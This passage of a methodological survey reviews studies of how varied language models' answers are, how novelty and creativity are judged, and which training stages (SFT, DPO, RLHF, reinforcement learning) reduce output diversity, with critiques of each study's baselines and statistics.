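Jiang and colleagues used another measure that doesn't need a similarity threshold. For each query, they pooled the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 that were most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. They reasoned that if every model gave distinctive answers, all 50 would come from a single model, so eight suggests that the models' answers overlap.

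Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the scale also needs an upper end. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would be like a random draw from the pool. Each model would have about a one in eight chance of being left out, so the draw would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight models is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody has measured what 25 varied writers would score on the same queries, so the figure doesn't support a strong conclusion in either direction.

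### What the October 2026 revision changed

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after the reanalysis. They changed their claim that the metaphors "form just two primary clusters" to "two primary *visual* clusters", which limits it to how the plot looks. They also softened the captions of that plot and of the chart of similarity within models, along with a passage about remedies. In the first version of that passage, they reported that much of the repetition remained when they tested one sampling method, and concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues had objected that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other methods, and that the paper did not test a change in training.

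The abstract still reports a "pronounced" hivemind effect, and the conclusion, the 79%, the range of 71% to 82% and the count of eight models are unchanged. Keeping the measurements is reasonable because the reanalysis largely confirmed them, finding an average similarity within a model of 0.805 in the 15 newer models. Keeping the appendix's mention of a river/weaver "dichotomy" is less reasonable, since weaving appears in about one in 30 of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues labeled.

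### People as the baseline

The most direct way to test whether models are less varied than people is to give both the same task. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) did this with three standard creativity tests. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a book or a fork. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. Forward Flow starts from one word and asks for a chain of up to 20 associations. An example chain in Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* begins "fire, candle, wax, hair, comb, honey, bee".

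The researchers collected answers from 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison they kept seven models, one from each developer, so that similarities between models from the same developer wouldn't make the whole group look more alike. They then measured the average embedding distance between responses from different models and between responses from different people.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people |
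|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

People's responses differed more from one another than the models' did on all three tests. But the models' individual responses scored about as high for originality as people's, slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on the third, so someone who saw only one model's answers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

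The size of the gap is less certain. Models and people format their lists differently, and an embedding can reflect format as well as content. When Wenger and Kenett used only the one-word answers to the alternative uses test, the distances rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. The gap was still clear but half as large, so the form of the answers may account for much of the original difference. The seven models also make only 21 pairs, which are not independent because each model belongs to six of them. The study's extremely small p-values, one of them below 10⁻⁷⁹, therefore suggest more precision than seven models can provide.

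Switching to another developer's model may not increase variety much, since five Llama models were about as far apart as the seven unrelated models (0.441 and 0.445). A system prompt that demanded bold, original answers and promised $200 for the top score raised the distance on the alternative uses test from 0.459 to 0.576. Even a prompt that asked for bland and generic answers raised it, to 0.492.

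*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares a group of models with a group of people. This suits the question of what happens when many people who used to think for themselves start consulting chatbots. It doesn't show whether one model asked 50 times repeats itself more than one person asked 50 times would. The study's distances also can't be compared with the 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas, because they were computed on whole lists of answers with a different embedding model.

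### When the "human" answers come from a machine

Researchers usually recruit people for such tests through online platforms, where participants can paste the question into a chatbot. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three of their prompts, but didn't use the submissions as a baseline because they suspected that models had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett began with 114 participants and removed 12 who had finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. Such checks catch careless participants and simple bots but may miss someone who takes their time and uses a chatbot. So they also looked at older data from tests that people had taken in person, before chatbots were common. The older responses were more varied than the new ones on the alternative uses test and less varied on the other two tests, so there was no consistent sign of contamination.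 The drawback of old data is that it is public, so models may have been trained on it and learned to imitate those answers.

Machine-written answers in the human sample would normally make people look more alike and so understate the gap between people and models. A study that finds a gap despite some contamination may therefore still be right about its direction, but a finding of no gap is harder to trust because models may have written the "human" answers. It is safest for researchers to collect answers under supervision and to include more than one kind of person, which NoveltyBench's sample of eight colleagues did not.

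### Search engines and base models

For factual questions, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a web search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes a study of 27 models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The researchers phrased the request for each topic in 200 ways, based on questions from real users, and collected about 70 million claims from the answers. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search did, by at least 18.7% even for GPT-5, the most varied model.

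A web search baseline reflects a choice people actually make, and it requires no volunteers. Counting claims also comes closer to measuring what a reader learns than comparing embeddings of whole answers does. But a search returns pages by many authors, so some of the difference comes from comparing one model with many people. Variety is also less clearly desirable here than in metaphors, because a search that returns a false claim alongside a true one is more varied than an answer that gives only the true one.

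Comparing a model with its own base version shows only what post-training changed. The two versions share an architecture and the same original training text, so these can't explain a difference such as the loss of variety in Olmo 3's stories. But a base model doesn't reliably answer the prompt, and a fair comparison has to discount the variety that comes from wandering off topic. A base model's output can also be less varied than people's, so a post-trained model that matched it might still be homogeneous by human standards. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested base models but plan to.

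### A checklist for claims of homogeneity

1. Find the baseline. If it consists of answers to unrelated prompts, the size of the gap means very little. If there isn't one, the study has measured similarity and nothing more.
2. Check that the baseline fits the conclusion. A claim about the effect on culture needs a comparison with many people, and a claim about post-training needs the base model.
3. Make sure that both sides had the same prompts, similar answer lengths and the same embedding model.
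4. Look for the share of answers that express the most common idea, and read some of the answers. An average similarity or a two-dimensional plot can't replace this.
5. Ask how the researchers chose the prompts, and where the example in the headline ranks among them.
6. If the score is unfamiliar, work out what it would be if the models had nothing in common and if they were interchangeable.
7. Where people provided the baseline, find out who they were and what stopped them from using a chatbot. Be most suspicious if the study found no difference.
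8. Treat advice about remedies as a separate claim. It needs a test of the remedy, however good the evidence of homogeneity is.

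## Judging whether an answer is new and worth having

Judging novelty means comparing an answer with earlier work rather than with the model's other answers. Methods differ in which part of an answer they compare and what they compare it with, and none is reliable alone.

### Matching sequences of words

The most literal method is to check whether the word sequences in an answer appear in the model's training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) describes a search tool for this and illustrates the method with letters instead of words. If the training text is "hello" and "world", the string "lloyd" contains one new letter out of five, two new pairs out of four ("oy" and "yd") and two new triples out of three ("loy" and "oyd"). Longer sequences are more likely to be new whoever writes them, so the model's result needs to be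 compared with the result for human writing.

Merrill and colleagues measured how much of the Pythia models' output was new by searching for it in the Pile, the 334 billion tokens of text the models were trained on. For comparison, they used text that people wrote after the Pile's cutoff date, because 2.4% of the Pile's held-out documents matched training text from beginning to end. In the human text, 98% of ten-token sequences were new, compared with 93% in text from the largest Pythia model. But a larger share of token pairs was new in the model's text (8%) than in the human text (5%). Much of the copied text was software licenses and standard code, so a low novelty score isn't always a fault.

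Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, use the web as the reference instead. For a given length L, their Creativity Index measures the share of an answer's words that aren't part of any sequence of L or more words found on the web. It then adds up these shares over a range of L. Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word sequence that also appears on the web, and no other match longer than four words. For L from 5 to 8, the share is 12/20, or 0.6. For L from 9 to 11, it is 1, so the total is 5.4 out of a possible 7.

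Extracts from published novels scored 52% higher for novelty than text by ChatGPT and other models of the time when both were checked for matches in 900 million web documents. The lead grew to 102% when close paraphrases also counted as matches, so some of the models' text was new in its wording but not in its content.

The choice of reference text can matter a lot. Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the index by 30% on average. By contrast, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, found that the share of new five-word sequences in OLMo 7B's lines of poetry rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after post-training. They searched the model's own training text rather than a general web collection, and suggest that this may explain the disagreement. But they tested only one pair of models, with SFT and DPO instead of RLHF, and neither study's result concerns diversity.

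### New but worthless

Random words would score highly on all these measures. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from New Yorker fiction and from model-written passages on the same subjects. An expression counted as creative if it made sense, fitted its context and seemed novel. Among the quarter of expressions with the most unusual word sequences, about 91% of the judgments were "not creative".

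The writers marked only about 7% of all the expressions as novel, so that figure makes sequence matching look less useful than it is. An increase of one standard deviation in sequence novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. The measure still makes errors in both directions. GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", an unusual sequence that didn't work in its context. A human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here" is made of common sequences, but a writer judged it creative. In human text, unusual sequences fitted their context as well as ordinary ones did, but in text by the OLMo models they fitted worse.

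Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine novelty and quality, each on a scale from 0 to 1, in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × novelty × quality / (novelty + quality)

The harmonic mean of novelty and quality stays close to the lower of the two values, so a nonsensical answer scores low even if it is very new. An answer with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with a novelty of 0.5 and a quality of 0.7 scores 0.58. Their ordinary averages, 0.55 and 0.60, are nearly equal.

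Novelty and quality also define a frontier, which is the best quality available at each level of novelty. For OLMo 7B, raising the temperature mostly increased novelty and reduced quality, and the combined score rose at first and then fell. Larger models and post-training moved the frontier outward.

The score depends on some arbitrary choices. It gives novelty and quality equal weight, which may not suit someone who is brainstorming and can easily discard bad ideas. It also depends on sequence length. For the post-trained OLMo's poetry, novelty was 0.40 with four-word sequences and 0.87 with six-word ones, so with longer sequences, differences in score come mainly from quality. GPT-4o rated the quality, and its ratings correlated with people's at only 0.53 to 0.62.

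The researchers conclude that models write less novel text than people, but the evidence is mixed. When novelty was measured with five-word sequences, the post-trained model scored 0.59 on poetry, compared with 0.36 for the reference answers. On practical problems that require improvised tools, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.73 for the references. On short stories it scored 0.55, compared with 0.50, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those reference stories, so the result doesn't compare the model with people.

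### Comparing feature by feature

A single score doesn't show what is new about an answer. *GENIE* (2026) scores a story separately on its characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. One language model writes about 17 questions for each writing prompt, such as where the story takes place. A second model answers them for the story being tested and for a reference population of 3,404 stories by 21 models, then rates how much the tested story's answers differ from the others. The story's score on a feature is the average difference over the questions about that feature.

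To test the measure, the researchers took 100 stories and changed one feature at a time. Separately, they paraphrased the stories without changing the content. A good measure of new content should give a different score when a feature changes, but not when only the wording does. The table gives the average change in each score, in standard deviations.

| Measure | One feature changed | Paraphrase only |
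|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.38 to 1.01 | 0.03 |
| Embedding distance | 0.22 to 0.81 | 0.45 |
| NoveltyBench's equivalence classifier | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 to 1.43 | 1.29 |

Paraphrasing a story raised the Creativity Index more than giving it a new plot did (1.29 against 0.93). The index was at some disadvantage, because the researchers used the 3,404 stories as its reference instead of the web. NoveltyBench's classifier was trained on shorter answers, so its failure here is a reason not to use it on long stories.

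*GENIE* measures distance from what other models have written, so a retelling of a famous novel could score well if none of the 21 models had retold it. *GENIE* tests this measure only on stories.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

The alternative uses test can produce four scores: the number of ideas, the number of categories they fall into, the amount of detail and the originality. For originality, trained raters usually give each idea 1 to 5 points according to how uncommon, remote and clever it is. They compare each idea with the other answers in the sample and with their own sense of what people normally say. A method that takes less work is to measure the embedding distance between the answer and the name of the object. The distance between "shovel" and "fling tennis balls for a dog to chase", for example, is 0.63.

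The divergent association test scores the ten words by the average distance between them, and researchers can then rank that score against other people's. The test doesn't compare the words with earlier work.

Many claims about machine creativity rest on such tests. *Artificial muses* (2023) compared 100 people with five chatbots on alternative uses, with raters who didn't know the source of each answer, and claimed in its subtitle that chatbots had reached "human-level creativity". Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, tested 14 models available in early 2025. All of them did better than the average person on alternative uses, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the top 10% of the human benchmark.

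### Judges who reward style

Rating thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use language models as judges. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human raters on 4,813 uses for a shoe or a fork. The answers came from 81 students and 81 runs of ChatGPT-4o. Two trained raters who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT an average originality score of 1.99, between the less original half of the students (1.96) and the more original half (2.11). OCSAI and CLAUS, two models fine-tuned on human ratings of this test, ranked ChatGPT above both halves, and so did ChatGPT-4o itself.

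Elaboration explains much of this. A model may suggest turning a shoe into a portable Zen garden and then describe the sand, the pebbles and the tiny rake. When the researchers reduced every answer to its core idea, ChatGPT-4o's average rating of its own answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06. All three judges then ranked the more original students first, although the difference in OCSAI's scores was too small to be conclusive.

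Domanti and colleagues overstate this result by calling it a reversal. Dividing the students by their scores guarantees that one half will outscore the other. ChatGPT's core ideas were still above the midpoint of the two halves on OCSAI's ratings (2.77 to 2.63), level with it on CLAUS's, and below it only on ChatGPT-4o's (2.06 to 2.41).

In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded answers from seven models to make them less wordy while keeping the ideas. They then used four automatic measures to compare both versions with answers from 30 people. The models' median lead in originality was 1.46 standard deviations before rewording and 0.80 after. If scores follow a bell curve, a random model answer would beat a random human answer about 85% of the time before rewording and 71% after. So style accounted for nearly half of the lead. The rest may reflect better ideas or traces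 of style that the rewording missed.

*Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?* (Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result for model judges. Its four model judges largely agreed with one another, with average correlations above 0.7, and did not favor their own answers over other models'. But judges that treat all models alike can still favor machine style over human style.

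Agreement among judges also doesn't show that they are right. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas collected five-sentence stories from 60 people and 60 models. Three model judges agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.86 to 0.94 on most questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two graduate students with creative-writing experience reached 0.62 to 0.90, and lay raters reached 0.43 to 0.71. The model judges and lay raters found the models' stories more creative, while the two experts generally agreed with automatic measures of novelty and surprise, which favored the human stories. Features such as the number of words influenced the lay and model ratings.

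Asking a model for several separate scores may not help either. Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, had 72 people with science or engineering training rate solutions to design problems. Their ratings of originality, cleverness, remoteness and uncommonness correlated at 0.45 to 0.67. When models saw a few scored examples first, their other three ratings correlated at up to 0.99 with originality, so they added almost nothing. But one expert's ratings are not enough, because individual ratings correlated at less than 0.5 with an earlier expert panel's scores.

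### Four measures on the same texts

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures on pairs of text collections, one supposedly more creative than the other. The measures were the Creativity Index, a model judge, the share of texts with stock grammatical patterns, and perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability. Each cell of the table gives the number for the supposedly more creative collection first. That number should be the higher of the two for every measure except stock patterns, where it should be the lower.

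| Collections | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Stock patterns | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people / by models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.0 / 7.4 | 77% / 97% | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unconventional / conventional solutions | 0.76 / 0.75 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 39% / 32% | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted / rejected research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.6 / 8.5 | 55% / 63% | 2.84 / 2.85 |

Three of the measures worked on plots, but only the model judge separated the two kinds of solution, and it failed on the papers. Perplexity didn't clearly separate any of the pairs. These failures are partly due to the labels. The researchers matched the papers on soundness and presentation, but reviewers accept papers for many other reasons besides creativity. When annotators compared sample pairs, they agreed with the labels only 73% of the time.

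Other problems don't depend on the labels. When the researchers ran a model judge three times on the same text, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. Changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question produced contradictory verdicts on about 20% of the solutions. The Creativity Index was sensitive to its settings. With one reference collection, the gap between human and model plots shrank from 0.19 to 0.09 when the maximum L rose from 7 to 11.

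Newer judges do somewhat better. Saakyan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a few examples and asked it to find the expressions that their writers had marked as novel. It scored about 41 out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, against 10 for random choices. For expressions that didn't fit their context, it scored about 14, against 2 for random choices. A model judge may therefore be more useful for spotting possible novelty than for confirming that an expression makes sense in context.

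### Original answers in a uniform set

Raters usually score answers one at a time, so their scores don't reflect repetition. If a model suggests a Zen garden whenever someone asks what to do with a shoe, and raters give that answer 4 out of 5, a hundred runs would average 4 while containing only one idea. A hundred people might average 3 and come up with sixty ideas, some of them better than the garden. A score based on rarity depends on which answers are pooled. The garden may be unique among a hundred people's answers, but if the model's hundred runs are added, it makes up about half of the pool.

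Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, measured how far each answer went beyond the clusters of recurring ideas in a pool of human and machine answers. On three tasks, people's answers that went further also got higher creativity scores, with standardized slopes of 0.45 to 0.67. For GPT-5-mini, the slopes were between −0.11 and 0.11. When 66 different models each listed ten uses for a brick, the slope was −0.01, compared with 0.66 for people. A high creativity score thus suggests that a person's answer adds something to the pool, but is almost no evidence that a model's answer does. The creativity scores came from automatic judges, so a bias toward machine style may partly explain the difference.

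Uniformity matters partly because models leave out good ideas as well as bad ones. Human ideas far from the models' usual ones did as well as or better than other human ideas on all nine outcomes that Moon and colleagues checked. College application essays containing such ideas got higher creativity ratings, and the students who wrote them later had slightly higher grades.

When a model "beats people" on a creativity test, its average answer has usually scored higher than the average person's. That is relevant to someone who wants one decent idea, but it doesn't show that a hundred model answers would contain more good ideas than a hundred people's, or that the best of them would be better. Testing those claims requires counting distinct ideas and comparing the top answers.

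### A procedure for judging novelty

The first step in judging whether an answer is new is to name the body of work it will be compared with and the cutoff date, for example "papers in this field up to June 2026". Training text is the right comparison only when the question is whether the model copied. If the training text isn't public, a web collection can only serve as a substitute for it.

Judging novelty requires searching for the idea as well as the wording, because a sequence search finds only copied passages. One way to find the same idea in other words is to reduce the answer to a sentence or two, search for several paraphrases of it, and read the closest matches. This matters most for research ideas, where new terminology can hide copying. Recording the nearest match and how the answer differs from it lets others check the judgment.

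The next step is to mix the answers with human ones and hide where each came from. One person should edit them all to a similar length and format, and a second should check that the ideas are unchanged. Experts should rate novelty and quality separately, then guess which answers came from a model. If they do clearly better than chance, the blinding has failed. A model can help sort a large collection, provided that someone repeats its ratings, varies the wording of the question and compares a sample of the ratings with the experts' scores.

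Finally, a study should report the agreement between judges together with how often they used each rating. Saakyan and colleagues report an agreement of 0.78 on novelty, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what coin flips would produce. This is only slightly above the roughly 0.74 that raters would score if each marked a random 7% of the expressions as novel.

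## Finding which training stage removes variety

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage. To find where variety disappears, researchers give every checkpoint the same prompts, draw the same number of answers under the same sampling settings, and measure how diverse each checkpoint's answers are. If the mean embedding distance between answers is 0.40 for the base model, 0.20 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.16 after preference training, the first stage removed 50% of the base model's diversity and the second removed 10% of it.

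These percentages may depend on the order of the stages. In the example, preference training removed a fifth of the variety that was left, but it might have removed far more if it had come first. Each stage also has its own data, so the comparison shows what a stage did to one model with one dataset, and the same method may have a different effect elsewhere. Few developers publish every checkpoint, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

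### The case against RLHF

Janus blamed RLHF with only a finished model as evidence. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared training stages directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, then continued training it with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version at temperature 1. The RLHF version's summaries were much less varied in wording (EAD) and in meaning (embedding distance), though a contradiction score showed no meaningful difference.

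They also found that summaries of *different* posts became slightly less varied after RLHF. The reward model alone can't explain that drop. When they drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, variety across posts stayed the same or rose on the same two measures. A stronger KL penalty reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, even though it should hold the model closer to its more varied fine-tuned version.

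The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In initial tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the versions, possibly because their measures suit short texts and RLHF made the answers longer. They also didn't test the base model, so they couldn't tell how much variety fine-tuning had already removed.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) examined each step of a controlled pipeline and reported that fine-tuning and reward-based training affect token-level and output-level diversity differently. A stage can therefore appear to reduce diversity on one kind of measure but not the other.

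### Random numbers, hiding places and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to Meta's post-trained versions and to three checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, every post-trained version strongly favored 7. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still their most common answer, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

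In a game of hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent that could see the model's probabilities searched the place it was most likely to choose. A player choosing uniformly at random would win six rounds in seven, for a net score of 71.4 (the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost).

| Checkpoint | Net score, 8B | Net score, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 51.0 |
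| After SFT | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −55.2 | −33.6 |

SFT reduced variety the most, DPO reduced it nearly as much at 70B, and reinforcement learning reduced it little further. But in rock-paper-scissors, the same checkpoints lost more variety during DPO than during SFT; the 70B model lost 6 points during SFT and 13 during DPO. So the stage that reduces variety the most can change with the task, even when the models and training data stay the same.

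In the poetry test, three 70B models each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, and crowd workers compared them in pairs. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original on every topic. If the three models had been equally original, this would have happened about once in 81 tries. The base model never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the most preferred poem on only one topic. The ranking is rough because each poem appeared in about eight comparisons per criterion, and it measures originality, not diversity. Workers' preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and at −0.08 with originality, which is consistent with a typicality bias in the judgments used for preference training.

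### Three routes through Olmo 3

The most detailed comparison is the April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues. They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested social questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt, usually for about 500 prompts per task, and removed any written reasoning before measuring diversity.

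The checkpoints come from three model lines, Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think models reason in writing before they answer, and their SFT data came from two other models. Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's mean embedding distance, averaged over the tasks.

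| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The sampling settings can't explain losses this large. All the models used a temperature of 0.6, which is lower than the 1.0 recommended for the base model. This made the base model's answers about 11% less varied, so if anything it made the losses look smaller.

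The table's SFT results for the Think and Instruct lines aren't directly comparable, because the Instruct line started its SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had already lost 62% of its variety, and the second round of SFT restored 24 percentage points. This is good evidence that SFT can increase variety as well as reduce it. The second round used data from more sources, but the table doesn't show whether that caused the increase, because retraining such a narrow model on other data might have had a similar effect.

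DPO then removed 23 of the Instruct line's remaining 62 points, more than a third, but only 4 of the Think line's remaining 38, about a tenth. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models' answers were already so similar that DPO had little left to suppress. Conclusions about how much of the loss DPO causes would therefore differ depending on which line was studied.

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, the Instruct line lost 20% at SFT and 53% at DPO. On HumanEval, which contains programming problems, it lost 73% at SFT and 4% at DPO. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, DPO restored 21 points before reinforcement learning removed 37. Both lines ended with 22% of the base model's variety on PRISM, which contains conversations about contested values. This loss could mean that users hear fewer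 points of view, although embedding distance can't show which ones have disappeared.

On GSM8K and story writing, RL-Zero kept the base model's variety largely because it still behaved like the base model, so its 93% is a weak reason to skip SFT and DPO. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time, but chose the Think and Instruct models' stories 97% of the time.

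A large gain in accuracy doesn't always come with a loss of overall variety. In one RL-Zero model that trained for longer on programming tasks, first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, while the mean distance between answers rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44.

### Switching off written reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models give similar answers because reasoning first leads them to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models had to answer at once. They report that this restored no diversity on any task, and conclude that the loss comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their output.

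For most tasks, their figures support the claim that removing reasoning restores no variety. On the 12 tasks other than summarization, the final Think model's mean distance averaged 0.118 both with and without reasoning. But removing reasoning restored some variety on the three summarization tasks. The distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 and from 0.09 to 0.17 on two sets of news articles.

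These gains came with worse summaries. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model preferred the Think model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% of the time without it. Switching off reasoning is therefore a poor remedy. The paper concludes more broadly that changes at the time of answering can't solve the problem alone, but supporting that conclusion would also require tests of other prompts and sampling methods.

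### The gap grows with model size

Bigger models might keep more variety because they have learned more. Springer, Advani and colleagues tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (May 2026), using four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labeled each story on eight features, such as its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

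Entropy rose with size among base models but fell among the post-trained versions, so the gap between them widened. Prompts that asked for a brainstorm first, or for several different stories at once, increased entropy but did not close the gap. In the Llama family, asking for several stories also kept entropy roughly constant as size increased, instead of falling.

Springer and colleagues think larger models lose more variety because they fit the narrow post-training data more closely. In their own fine-tuning runs, models that predicted held-out post-training data better wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further. They propose annotation-anchored training as a remedy, partly because of these results. Their explanation for the larger loss is plausible for SFT, but the Qwen and Llama comparison can't isolate its effect, because the developers' released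 versions had also gone through preference training.

The trend may not hold for every kind of variety. West and Potts found that random numbers from the 70B models, including the base model, were further from uniform than those from their 8B counterparts. In hide-and-seek, however, the 70B base model and Tulu checkpoints were less predictable than the 8B versions.

These comparisons mostly measure what a model does by default. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of default answers from a loss of steerability, meaning how far a prompt can move the model toward other perspectives. A model with a narrow default may still give other answers when prompted for them.

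### How much of the loss is bad answers?

A base model's answers differ partly because some of them are wrong, irrelevant or incoherent. Post-training is supposed to remove those answers, and removing them lowers the diversity score. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), by Lake, Choi and Durrett, argues that this quality control largely explains the apparent loss of diversity.

The paper's title suggests a second possibility. A model has distributional pluralism if its separate answers reflect the spread of opinion, and Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable opinions. Suppose a base model argues for a policy in eight answers and against it in eight, while the post-trained model sets out both sides every time. The post-trained model's answers vary far less, but anyone who reads one learns about both positions. This doesn't make up for the lost variety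 when a task calls for one choice, such as a plot or a baby's name.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), by Shypula and colleagues, counts diversity only among outputs that are good enough, and finds that preference-tuned models score higher on this measure. Suppose a base model gives 16 different answers, of which 4 are usable, while a tuned model gives 16 usable answers that express 6 ideas. The base model has the higher overall diversity score, but the tuned model offers more usable ideas, 6 rather than 4. The number of usable ideas is what matters to someone who reads every answer and discards the bad ones.

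Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to try to separate the variety lost by removing errors from the variety lost among correct answers. They measured the mean distance between all of a model's answers, then between the correct ones alone. On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for the final Think model. The distance between correct answers fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. About 70% of the loss on this task therefore remains after discarding the errors, and this part is genuine narrowing.

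The paper reports that genuine narrowing makes up 83% of the loss of variety on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval. The final models' averages in its appendix imply somewhat different shares: above 90% for IFEval, 60% to 71% for mathematics, 62% to 65% for MBPP (the largest discrepancy) and about 10% for HumanEval. The share depends heavily on the task in both sets of figures, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

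The HumanEval figure is especially unreliable. The distance between correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model solved at least twice, and the base model solved few problems that often. Those problems were probably easier than average, with less room for different solutions. The paper also reports inconsistent accuracies for the base model, 1.6% in one table and 18% in another.

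Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers as the final one, helps less when a model's correct answers have lost variety. Voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had less room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models with the same accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

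Stories can't be filtered for correctness, so this method can't separate the variety lost by removing bad writing from the variety lost among good stories, where it matters most. The judge model strongly preferred the post-trained stories, which suggests that some of the base model's variety came from bad writing, but doesn't show that the good stories stayed as varied as before.

### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

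Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers clearly makes models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Critics argue that it does so by concentrating on solutions the base model could already find, and that this makes some problems harder to solve.

The evidence rests on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

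pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers among 16, pass@5 is 1 − 2,002/4,368, or 0.54.

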